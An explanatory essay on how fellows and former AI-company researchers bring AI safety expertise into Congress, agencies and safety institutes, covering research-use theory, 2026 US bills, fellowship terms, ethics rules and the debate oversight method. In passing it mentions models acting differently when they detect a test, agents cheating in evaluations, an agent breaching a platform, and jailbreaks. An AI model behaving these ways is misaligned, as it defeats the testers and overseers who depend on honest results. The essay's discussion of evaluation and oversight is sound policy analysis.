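# Technologists and policy fellows inside government as carriers of AI safety knowledge

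## How people carry research into policy

Governments that write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need technical knowledge, and most of the people who have it work in companies, universities and a few research organisations. Some of these people go to work for the state. Fellows join a legislator's office, a committee or an agency for a fixed term, and usually an outside body pays them. Other researchers leave an AI company for a safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. AI safety is the study of how such models could do serious harm, either because somebody misuses them or because their developers lose control of them. Scholars of public administration have studied how research reaches officials since the 1970s, mostly with social science in mind, and several of their ideas apply to AI with little change.

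### An aide and a clause on testing

Suppose an aide in Congress, a lawyer by training, has to advise a member on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. Section 4(a) would require each large AI developer to publish a framework covering how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it assesses each model against them. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also review the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation must submit the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), metrics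 and methods it proposes to use, and an Under Secretary must find every element of that plan adequate.

"Adequate" is the difficult word to interpret. The aide can do a good deal without technical help, such as noticing that the bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but later refers to them by letter. The aide can also learn from a good briefing paper what rival bills propose, what developers already publish and where experts disagree. The paper will be less useful for judging whether a particular test result supports a particular finding.

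A developer might report that its model succeeds at some dangerous task 5 per cent of the time, well under the developer's own threshold. If attempts are independent and a user can tell when one has worked, fifty attempts give about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). The 5 per cent also depends on which tools the testers gave the model, how much effort they put into their prompts and whether they switched off its safeguards. The test problems may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the score. Or the model may have behaved differently because something in the prompt revealed that it was being tested, which could raise or lower the score. A general report can list all of these problems, but the aide needs to know which of them matter for this result, and the quickest way to find out is to ask somebody who has run such tests.

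### Weiss's models of research use

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who had worked with the US government for years, distinguished seven meanings of research use in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). She hoped that social scientists who understood these meanings would have more influence on policy and be less disappointed with the influence they had.

In the knowledge-driven model, basic research produces a discovery, applied researchers find out whether it is practical, engineers develop it, and people use it because it exists. Weiss took this sequence from the natural sciences and doubted that it held for social science, whose findings seldom compel anyone to act. In an AI version, researchers would invent and publish a reliable test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and legislators would then require the test.

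The problem-solving model starts with officials who face a decision. They see that they lack some information, look for or commission a study that supplies it, and apply the result. People who complain that governments ignore research usually have this model in mind. Weiss thought that it seldom happened, because it requires many conditions to be met at once. The decision must be well defined and within the officials' authority. The findings must be clear, reach those officials in time, make sense to them, and not run against strong political interests. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise much the same picture, in which a single decision-maker begins with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it.

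The aide's case fits neither model well. The aide has no finished test to adopt, and one missing fact would not resolve the dispute, which is partly over how much risk to accept. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no study can settle that balance for a legislator.

Weiss's interaction model describes a less orderly process, in which people working on a policy gather information from administrators, politicians, journalists, interest groups, clients, aides, friends and researchers. Researchers rarely have conclusions that bear directly on the issue, and even more rarely have a body of evidence that all points the same way. They can, however, take part in a continuing exchange in which the participants move by steps towards a response. Weiss drew on David Donnison, a British scholar of social policy, who had described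 how two British laws came about. In his account, ministers could not wait for the research to finish, and people from politics, technology, practice and research contributed on equal terms, each expert in a few things and ignorant of most.

An exchange over a testing clause might go like this. The aide asks whether the bill could require developers to test their models for deception. A technologist answers that no agreed test exists, but that developers could disclose how they looked for deception and what they found. The lawyer drafting the bill objects that a court could not enforce such a loose duty, and a company's lobbyist objects that disclosure would expose trade secrets. After several rounds they settle on something none of them had proposed at the start, a confidential report to an agency in a format the agency prescribes. In the process, the technologist learns about law and the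 aide learns about models.

If policy is made the way Weiss describes, it is hard to say afterwards what any one participant contributed, which makes a fellow's effect hard to measure. Weiss also does not claim that this process produces good policy. The outcome depends on who takes part, and a well-informed participant can still lose to a better-connected one.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

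Later writers usually classify the use of research by what officials do with it. In instrumental use, officials base a specific decision on it. For example, the computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used to train and later modify a model, but not the power used to answer questions, although more of that can also improve the model's performance. An aide who learns this and asks for an amendment has used research instrumentally.

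Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem. The same aide might come to see a test score as the joint product of the model, its tools and the testers' effort, rather than as a fixed property of the model. This need not change any clause, at least not soon. Weiss called the gradual spread of such ideas "enlightenment", and she warned that outdated and oversimplified ideas spread in the same way. Conaway, who has spent her career between education research and policy, recommends an earlier article by Weiss for the point that officials turn to research mainly "to orient themselves to problems", and probably do so far more often than they take a decision straight from a report.

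Symbolic use means that officials cite research to justify a position they already hold. A member who has decided to oppose the bill may quote a study on the unreliability of benchmarks and never read past its abstract. Two more of Weiss's models belong here. In the political model, research is ammunition for a side that has already formed. In the tactical model its content hardly matters, because officials point to a study in progress as a reason to put off a decision. (Her seventh model, in which research and policy both follow the intellectual currents of their day, does not fit any of the three uses.)

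Landry and colleagues, in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, repeat an objection that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories, which limits their validity as measures. The objection has some force for AI policy. If a fellow's influence counts as conceptual whenever nobody can point to a decision it changed, no evidence could ever show that a fellow had no influence.

### Are researchers and officials two communities?

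In the same year as Weiss's article, the American social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that officials make so little use of research because they and researchers live in two communities with different values, rewards and languages. Researchers gain by publishing something new, with all its qualifications, and can take two years over it, while officials gain by having a defensible answer within days. Caplan adapted the idea from C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist who had described the humanities and the natural sciences as "two cultures" twenty years earlier.

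If Caplan was right that researchers and policymakers form two communities, the case for fellows is simple, because a person from one who works in the other can translate. But the two may be less separate than he suggested. For *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* (2016), Newman, Cherney and Head surveyed more than 2,000 policy officials in Australia and interviewed 126 public servants in depth. They concluded that the two-communities picture may be "misleading and flawed". Some officials valued and used academic research much more than others, and there was a further division inside government between politicians and administrators.

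Their evidence comes from one country and is not specific to AI, but the pattern is easy to recognise in Washington. Researchers at think tanks draft bill text, and AI companies employ former officials to talk to current ones. Representative Jay Obernolte holds a master's degree in artificial intelligence. A technologist adds less to an office like his than to one where nobody has read a technical paper.

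### Why presence may carry what documents do not

Part of what an expert knows never gets written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, he noted that people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in 1974 among physicists trying to copy a new type of laser. All the successful builders he met had been in contact with people who already had a working one, and none had relied on the published papers alone.

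People who test AI models acquire this sort of knowledge. Someone who has read hundreds of transcripts of test runs gets a sense of whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly built test, such as one the model failed because a piece of software was missing. But an aide does not need to run tests, and will not learn how by sitting near someone who can, so the office gains that person's judgement only for as long as the person stays.

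A more ordinary advantage is timing, because a person inside a legislator's office hears about a redraft while there is still time to comment on it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of changes under which more protective state laws would survive, so published analyses of the July version were out of date on that point. Ten days later the full text was still not public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats had meanwhile won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse.

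Trust matters because aides cannot check most technical claims and have to judge the people who make them. A colleague who works for the same legislator can see a confidential draft and can admit to being unsure without losing a client. But aides also check less when they trust a colleague. A colleague's mistaken remark may go straight into the draft, and unlike a published report, it leaves no record for critics to examine.

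A technologist in the room can also question claims on the spot. When a company's representative tells an aide that a model passed its safety tests, the technologist can ask how many attempts the testers made, on which version, and who chose the pass mark. Similar questions might reveal gaps in a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that companies would have to report only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave), and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test,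 with a model that OpenAI had not released, so on that reading the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

Someone who had run such tests might well have asked about the exemption during drafting. But seeing the problem took no technical training, and a trade reporter who had both texts noticed it, so the example supports early and careful reading at least as much as expertise. An aide could also call a professor, which works well when the aide knows there is something to ask. Often the aide doesn't know, and that is the best argument for having a technologist nearby.

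### What would have to be true

The interaction model holds here only if the person knows something the office doesn't. One example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to review a covered model before its release. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy anyway. Whether the clause has any effect therefore depends on how long a serious test takes, which someone who has run one can judge much better than someone who has only read about it. A fellow with a general interest in AI may know no more about this than the aide. This knowledge also ages quickly, since methods that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's.

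The office's staff must also listen to the newcomer. They may instead assign the newcomer letters to answer, or ask only for arguments that support what the member has already decided. The second is symbolic use of research, however expert the newcomer is.

The person must also be present when decisions are made, which is hard to arrange. The FRONTIER Act would leave the minimum requirements for assessments to the Commerce Department, whose Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. A technologist in a House office could therefore influence the wording of the statute but have no part in choosing the tests. Party leaders may also settle a clause in a late-night meeting that no fellow attends.

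Fellowships and moves from AI companies into safety institutes meet these conditions to different degrees. A fellow in a legislature works close to the drafting of laws but may never have worked on an advanced model. A researcher who has just left a company knows the current models well, but joins an institute that tests and advises and seldom writes the law. Technical knowledge can also reach Congress in other ways. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft had rules on testing and on who may pay the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

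Anthropic knows far more than the aide about what tests can detect, and it has a stake in which tests become law. Supporters of fellowships and of hiring from companies say that officials need their own technical judgement to deal with such offers. Critics answer that a fellow's funder or a researcher's former employer may have shaped which risks that person takes seriously, and that an office without other experts cannot easily tell whether this has happened.

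## How fellowships place technologists in legislatures and agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, recruits people who understand new technologies and pays them to work on US policy. Its founders expected lawmakers to struggle with AI as they had with social media, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). According to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, it had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training another 35, its largest cohort so far. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and critics object to that funding.

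### From application to placement at Horizon

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) contains Horizon's call for applications for the cohort that starts work in 2027. The call offers three levels of fellowship, and the highest is new that year.

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
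| Fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. They can sometimes renew for a second term. Junior fellows never enter government during the fellowship, so Horizon has placed fewer technologists in public offices than its total number of fellows.

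Horizon looks for expertise in a technology but defines it broadly. Coursework, research, policy writing and "deep self-study" can all count, and past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists. An office that needs someone who has tested advanced AI models will therefore have to ask about that experience at interview.

Applicants for Horizon's 2027 fellowship had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. Interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test followed, and Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

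Successful applicants train from January to March, for ten weeks according to a notice Rutgers University posted for its students. The training is remote and part-time, so they can keep a job or finish a degree. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. The call for applications mentions no technical instruction in AI, so fellows' knowledge of models is mostly what they had when they applied.

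Matching takes place in April and May. Each fellow decides which organisations to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice. The hosts then make their own offers. Horizon reports that it matches nearly all fellows and that most receive several offers. Horizon pays the salary, so an office's offer to take a full-time fellow does not show that it would spend its own budget on technical advice. Fellows usually start in summer, and the host directs and supervises all of their work.

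The process takes most of a year, and methods of testing AI go out of date quickly. A fellow who keeps working on AI until the placement begins will lose little current knowledge, but someone who left a laboratory before applying may lose a good deal. Horizon also runs a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as it can. The notice on Opportunity Desk, a website that lists such openings, describes people who can contribute "from day one", typically with at least two to six years of experience, or ten to fifteen for senior posts. Some are deeply technical, and others know policy better.

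### TechCongress and its 2026 cohort

TechCongress is older than Horizon and places nearly all its fellows in Congress. According to Wikipedia's *TechCongress*, Travis Moore created it after six years in the House of Representatives, in response to problems he saw there. The same entry lists 6 of 15,000 congressional staff as having a technical background. That figure must be out of date, since thirty former TechCongress fellows had taken full-time jobs on Capitol Hill by mid-2025.

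That count of thirty comes from TechCongress's call for its 2026 cohort (TechCongress, 2025). TechCongress had placed 123 fellows in all, 14 of them in 2025, and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026. To do so, it broadened its definition of a technologist to include experts in digital public services, climate technology, criminal justice and space science.

TechCongress' January 2026 class fell short of 20 fellows. The class list, *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, has 16 names, while the later announcement of placements, *Where They're Serving*, has 15. The same 15 people appear in both with the same host offices. The sixteenth has no office beside his name, and TechCongress gives no reason. Most likely, 16 people joined the programme and 15 took up placements.

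Ten of the 15 went to the House and five to the Senate. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans, and one for the House Appropriations Committee, for which no party is given in the announcement. Their backgrounds vary. One led work on responsible AI at GitHub, the software platform, another designed cryptography at LinkedIn, and a third is a former Army officer who analysed strike weapons.

Nine of the 15 announced descriptions of TechCongress fellows' duties mention AI, in areas such as AI and energy, AI and the future of work, or AI for national security. None of the 15 mentions catastrophic risk or the testing of advanced models, and none of the fellows' short biographies mentions experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Descriptions this brief can leave a lot out, and "AI governance", which one fellow covers for Senator Brian Schatz, could include catastrophic risk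 or model testing. Still, TechCongress supplies Congress with general technical skill, only some of which bears on AI safety.

Representative Lori Trahan is one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a major AI safety bill. Her TechCongress fellow is a software developer with two degrees in computer science, but his announced subject is consumer protection, with a focus on privacy. An office can therefore host a technologist and sponsor an AI safety bill in the same year without assigning the technologist to the bill.

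### A one-time fellowship in federal agencies

In 2024 TechCongress announced a programme much closer to AI safety. Fellows would receive $190,000 a year and spend 12 months in federal agencies, probably in the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. An independent board would choose them from anonymised applications. TechCongress would decide each fellow's agency when it made the offer, so they would have less choice of host than Horizon's fellows.

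TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, first called the AI Safety Fellowship, asked for at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science or a related field. Fellows would help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, starting in August or September 2024 after passing a federal background check. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when anyone who had started on time was less than halfway through the fellowship.

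TechCongress said from the outset that it would not repeat the programme. It wanted to persuade agencies to create permanent posts by showing that such experts were worth hiring. It had tried this once before, in 2020, with a fellowship that supplied Congress with digital specialists during its move to remote working. The House later set up and funded its own digital service.

### Older and government-paid programmes

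The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has run policy fellowships for much longer. In 1973, it joined societies of physicists, mechanical engineers and electrical engineers in sponsoring its first seven fellows on Capitol Hill. It now places more than 250 scientists and engineers a year across all three branches of the federal government, according to the web page *AAAS STPF* (Science & Technology Policy Fellowships). That is about sixteen times as many as TechCongress placed in 2026, though the AAAS fellows come from every branch of science.

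The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank on the political right, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Unlike the others, it trains people who already work in policy. FAI and Horizon also hold a joint workshop on AI policy in Washington, and many past participants have gone on to fellowships at one or the other, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Training existing staff avoids relying on an expert who leaves after a year, since the aide who learns what a benchmark measures also handles the bill. But the aide will still lack the experience of someone who has tested models for a living.

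The federal government pays the Presidential Innovation Fellows, so they don't depend on a donor. The programme also starts from the host's needs, whereas Horizon fellows look for a host themselves. According to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us*, agencies had to submit a project by December 2023 for the 2024 AI cohort, and the programme then interviewed the agencies that looked promising. An agency that has had to describe a project probably has some idea of what it wants a technologist to do.

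The next table compares the terms of the three programmes in which an outside body pays.

| Programme | Who pays | Who selects | Who supervises | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Horizon | Horizon picks the cohort; hosts and fellows then choose each other | The host organisation | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term |
| TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship | TechCongress | TechCongress picks the cohort; offices and committees interview fellows | The member or committee | 12 months, with an optional 13th |
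| TechCongress AI Security Fellowship (2024 only) | TechCongress | An independent board; agency settled with the offer | The agency | 12 months |

### The working year

TechCongress fellows start in January with three weeks of orientation on how a bill moves through Congress and how the House differs from the Senate. Former fellows talk about their placements. The new fellows then interview with offices and committees. Once placed, they typically brief members and staff, research legislation, meet interest groups, and prepare for hearings or markups (meetings at which a committee amends a bill), according to a notice carried by the technology site TechCityNg.

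Before a markup of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a fellow might read the amendments other members had filed and write a few lines on the technical effect of each. If an amendment changed the bill's computing threshold to count only a model's initial training, the fellow could point out that a developer might stay under the threshold by moving more of the work into later modification. Spotting this doesn't take deep expertise, but someone has to check the amendment for such loopholes, often at short notice.

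TechCongress says its fellows have helped organise hearings, including one on semiconductor manufacturing with the chief executives of Intel and Micron and one on how Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube affect children. It also says one fellow supported work on Senator John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, which would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and self-certify the safety of the riskier ones. It does not explain what the fellow contributed.

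Other fellows have worked on Congress's own technology. They helped create a system for submitting bills electronically and a tool for signing House documents. In 2026, one fellow was improving how the House Appropriations Committee tracks its public proceedings, and another's job in Senator Mark Warner's office included helping staff use AI in their research. This work may well be worth funding, but it doesn't bring knowledge of AI risk into policy.

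Before his fellowship with the majority staff of the Senate Small Business Committee, Lars Schönander worked at FAI, where he made policy recommendations to congressional staff. In TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, he recalls that it felt strange to do this "without knowing what it was like to make policy in Congress". The fellowship taught him how people put a policy into effect, and he thinks it has made him a more effective advocate.

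Fellows in agencies do different work. TechCongress said its AI Security Fellows would prepare threat assessments with experts from across government, help draft technical guidelines, advise agency leaders, and inform the tests of AI capabilities that other engineers were building. At the Commerce Department, such work could later include the assessment rules under the FRONTIER Act.

### The legal basis for fellows in agencies

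The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets outside bodies pay for fellows in federal agencies but not in Congress, though press accounts sometimes say it covers both. An IPA assignment is a temporary posting to a "Federal agency" from a university, a state or local government, or certain other organisations. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title defines a federal agency to cover the executive branch, the courts and a list of bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list still includes the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The definition does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices.

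One possible way round this is that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the Act's list. But a senator's personal office is not much like the Library of Congress, which is already on it, and the regulations under the Act repeat the list without adding any part of either chamber. Unless OPM has decided otherwise, a fellow in a congressional office who is paid by an outside organization serves under House or Senate rules.

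For agencies, the regulations set out how an assignment works. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), from the online edition of the federal regulations, lays down these main conditions:

- A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the person has to certify this, and it examines the nonprofit's bylaws and tax status to do so.
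- The person must already have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position.
- The person, the agency and the home organisation all sign a written agreement before the assignment begins.
- An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more if the parties agree.
- The agency or the home organisation can end it at any time, and it ends automatically if the person stops being employed by the home organisation.

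The Act allows the posting with or without reimbursement from the federal agency, so a home organisation such as a nonprofit can pay the whole salary, at no cost to the taxpayer.

The 90-day condition is easier to meet for a professor on loan from a university than for a new fellow. Horizon starts paying a salary only when the placement begins, so a fellow arriving at an agency would apparently not yet have worked for Horizon for 90 days. The fellow might qualify through another eligible employer, or the agency might rely on some other legal authority, though Horizon's call for applicants does not name one. Some outside-paid technologists in agencies may therefore not be on IPA assignments.

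### How Congress admits outside-paid fellows

In 1977 the House barred members from keeping "unofficial office accounts", private money that supplements the public funds for running their offices. A commission had concluded that it was improper for a company or anyone else to pay for the official business of the House. An ethics committee then extended the ban to donated services because it saw no logical difference between giving an office money and giving it a worker. The House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), an updated version of a 1990 letter, describes this history.

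The House admits fellows under an exception for educational programmes. The programme must primarily benefit the fellow rather than the member or the office, and must not give special interest groups an undue advantage. According to the House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), an organisation with no ties to a congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members may choose which fellow they take, but they may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. They also should not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, except by adding to the fellow's knowledge.

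The committee defines a fellow as someone on a mid-career education programme whose sponsoring employer continues to provide their usual pay. In one of its examples, a pharmaceutical company pays a scientist's salary for a year while she serves with the House science committee. This is allowed as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. By the same reasoning, an AI company with a suitable programme could lend one of its engineers to a House committee. People who leave their jobs to join Horizon or TechCongress fit the definition less well, but the exception also covers "similar educational programs".

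Technologists cannot avoid these rules by working unpaid. In the mid-1990s the committee found that a volunteer's work as an informal adviser to Representative Newt Gingrich broke its guidelines because it was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. An AI researcher with savings and a free year therefore could not just join a member's office as an unpaid adviser. The training that Horizon and TechCongress provide makes their fellows more useful and also helps make their placements permissible.

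This puts the rule somewhat at odds with the usual argument for fellowships. Supporters value fellows because offices lack technical expertise, but the House admits them on the ground that the fellows chiefly benefit. The Senate has a similar test. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether a programme exists mainly to educate the fellow or mainly to get the office's work done. A year like Schönander's passes easily, but a senior engineer who already knows how Congress works and spends the year drafting technical provisions would be harder to describe as a student. A fellow can learn and advise in the same meeting, but an office that wants a technologist purely for expertise would do better to hire one as staff.

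The Senate requires more disclosure about fellows than the House does. U.S. Senate's *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, Rule 41 of its standing rules, requires a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct as an employee would. The fellow's supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much. The supervisor does this on the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which is due soon after the fellow's first four weeks, at the end of every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. A fellow who stays from January to December could require six reports, all open to the public. The House guidance on fellows calls for no regular report like this. Anyone can therefore look up who is paying a technologist in Senator Warner's office, but the easiest source for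 one in Representative Trahan's office is the list that TechCongress chooses to publish.

Fellows at think tanks do not work for the government, so neither the IPA nor the congressional rules apply to them. Executive branch employees can also go to Congress on loan from their agencies. According to the House guidance, committees can borrow them for up to a year, but there is no legal provision for lending them to members' personal offices. For example, an AI specialist from the Commerce Department could help a committee with a bill on AI testing while the government kept paying the specialist's salary.

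### When the term ends

An IPA assignment is a loan from a home organisation, and after four continuous years the person must return there for at least 12 months before taking another. Horizon and TechCongress focus instead on what fellows do next. Horizon presents its fellowship as the start of a career in public service, and by its own count over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress offers fellows up to three sessions with a career coach.

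When a fellow leaves, the host office loses their knowledge of the bills they worked on. A TechCongress fellowship lasts one year, half the length of a Congress. The 2026 fellows were due to finish in December, or in January if they took the optional extra month, around the time the new Congress meets. If the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have to reintroduce it, a fellow who spent 2026 learning where its testing provisions were weak will have left, unless the office has found the money to keep them.

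## How AI company researchers move into government safety institutes

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then led a safety research team at Google DeepMind. In early 2024 he joined what is now UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The government pays his salary, so he didn't need a donor or placement programme. UK AISI tests models, whereas most fellows work in offices that make policy. Both UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have hired people from companies whose models they test. These recruits know current models well, but critics wonder how strict they will be with their former employers.

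### What a testing body needs

A safety institute wants to know the most that a model could help a capable and determined user do. Testers give the model tools and many attempts, and they may have to train it further on examples of the task. If they test it badly, it looks safer than it is. People at AI companies do this work regularly on the newest models, while most academics can use only the versions that companies release.

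Former company staff also know what to ask for. A company may keep a version of its model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A tester with only the public version may measure how often the model refuses but learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Someone who has worked at such a company will know that the other version probably exists and roughly how hard it is to share.

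Testing has become harder now that many models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of booking a flight in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. To catch that, a tester has to read through every step the agent took. It helps to have seen the shortcuts that models pick up in training, such as looking up an answer online instead of working it out. CAISI's own research blog has a post on agents that cheat in evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of CAISI under its newest name. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce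 Department that houses it.)

The best argument for hiring from AI companies is that a government without their former employees has to rely on what the companies tell it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that many of the people who really understand AI already work for the firms with the greatest stake in how governments regulate it. Hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. A government that refused to hire from these firms could still recruit from universities and from nonprofits that test models, but few of those recruits would have seen a frontier model being built.

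But this argument applies to only some of the work. A chemist who knows which step in making a nerve agent is hardest does not need to have worked on AI. UK AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, which the institute released in May 2024. Its lead developer, J.J. Allaire, was already known for creating RStudio, a tool for statisticians, and did not come from an AI company.

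### What the institutes offer

A researcher at an AI company mostly sees that company's models. Institute staff can test unreleased models from several competing companies and work with intelligence agencies and weapons specialists whose knowledge is secret. The work also appeals to people who worry about AI risk and would rather not help sell AI products. At an institute, they can take a worrying result straight to officials without first persuading managers who want to launch the model.

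Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting researchers from AI companies. According to Transformer, the British government exempted UK AISI from the usual limits on civil service pay to attract them. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, of which roughly half was an ordinary civil service salary and the rest an allowance for technical talent. A large AI company can still pay a senior researcher several times as much once shares are included, so recruits from industry usually take a pay cut.

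CAISI has less to offer. The main federal pay scale is capped just under $200,000, about what the Horizon Institute pays its senior fellows. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press. If each employee cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

### Building UK AISI

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, with £100 million to spend. It soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, when its parent department had very few AI researchers. His first senior researchers, including Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, came from universities.

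Jade Leung joined from OpenAI that autumn. She had trained in policy research and led work there on the governance of advanced AI, including regulation and safety protocols. A recruit from an AI company may therefore never have trained a model. Leung became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's adviser on AI. As adviser, she can take what the institute learns directly into policy discussions, much as the interaction model describes.

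The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. Irving joined a few months later as a research director and went on to become chief scientist. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at Google DeepMind, joined around the same time to lead research on AI's effects on society. People from industry and universities thus led much of UK AISI's science, while its first director, Oliver Ilott, was a career civil servant.

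A former DeepMind employee working at a government safety institute might go easy on DeepMind without being corrupt. Someone who spent five years at a company may trust its staff, accept its explanation for a bad result, or share its view of which risks are serious. Some may also still own shares, which is a matter for conflict-of-interest rules. The institute can reduce the risk of favouritism by putting people from rival companies and universities on the same team, and by publishing its results so that outsiders can check them.

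In May 2024, UK AISI reported that all five language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. These results do not suggest general leniency, but the institute identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell whether it had treated a former employer of its staff more gently than the others.

### How debate moved from OpenAI to UK AISI

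Irving's research on a method called debate shows what one person can carry from company to institute, because he published at each stage. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Suppose a model gives a legal opinion based on a thousand earlier cases, too many for the person judging it to read. In a debate, a second copy of the model argues against the first. If the second copy claims that the first misread a particular case, the person needs to check only that case. Developers would train both copies to win, hoping that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

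The paper makes this more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. If each claim in an argument rests on ten smaller claims, down through six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. A judge cannot check them all, but in a debate the opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows one path of six steps. A judge with limited (polynomial) time who reads a single proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle those in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

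The experiment in the 2018 paper was far simpler and used no language model or human judge. Two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a small image classifier, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

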